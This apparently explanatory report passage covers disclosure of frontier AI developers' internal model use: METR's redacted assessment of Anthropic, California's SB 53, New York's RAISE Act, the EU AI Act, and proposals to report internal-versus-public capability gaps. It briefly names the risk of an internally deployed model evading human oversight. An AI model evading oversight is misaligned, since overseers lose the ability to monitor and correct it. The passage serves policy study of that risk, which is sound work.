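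Anthropic had more control over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It let METR see internal test scores, data on training and staff surveys, and interview about 15 people, but it could remove any private information from the published version. It justified its heavy redactions by saying the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, and it limits voluntary disclosure in general, because the details that would best show how far ahead a developer is are often the ones its rivals most want. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

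### What the law makes developers reveal

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act are unusual in directly addressing internal deployment. Both require large frontier developers to publish a general framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use evades human oversight. The European Union's AI Act is accompanied by a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares what officials learn under each of these regimes.

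| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Mainly a high-level description of safety processes |
| Detailed report on a model | Before deployment to outsiders | Before deployment to outsiders | When the developer places it on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

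The American summaries go only to officials, so investors and the public learn nothing from them. Officials get the company's conclusions without the test data and cannot check them independently. New York requires developers to register, while California has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. California protects employees who report concerns, but Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in New York's law.

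Both states require a developer to review its safety assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A model might begin as an experiment for ten engineers and end up writing most of the company's code without passing a clear threshold. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily. By March the system may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure.

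Quarterly reports can also arrive too late. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Officials could have learned of such a model from the news before the next report was due.

It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper think it usually does, because the Act applies to systems that a provider puts into service "for own use". A recital adds that a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. On that reading, developers might owe detailed reports on internal models too, but they expect officials to receive mainly general descriptions.

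A developer might claim that a model that does AI research falls under an exception for systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that improving a commercial product is not purely scientific. Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides and regards the question as open.

None of these laws requires a developer to say how much better its internal models are than its public ones. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report this at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. They also want developers to publish internal scores on tests related to AI research and the share of internal computing that goes to unreleased models. Outsiders would then not need to guess *L* from leaks and release dates.

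The figures could help competitors and might push them to race harder, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted testers. They admit that outsiders would struggle to check the reports without access to the models, but they think developers have little reason to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. The record may deter outright lies, but a vague statement that an internal model is "somewhat more capable" would be hard to prove false.
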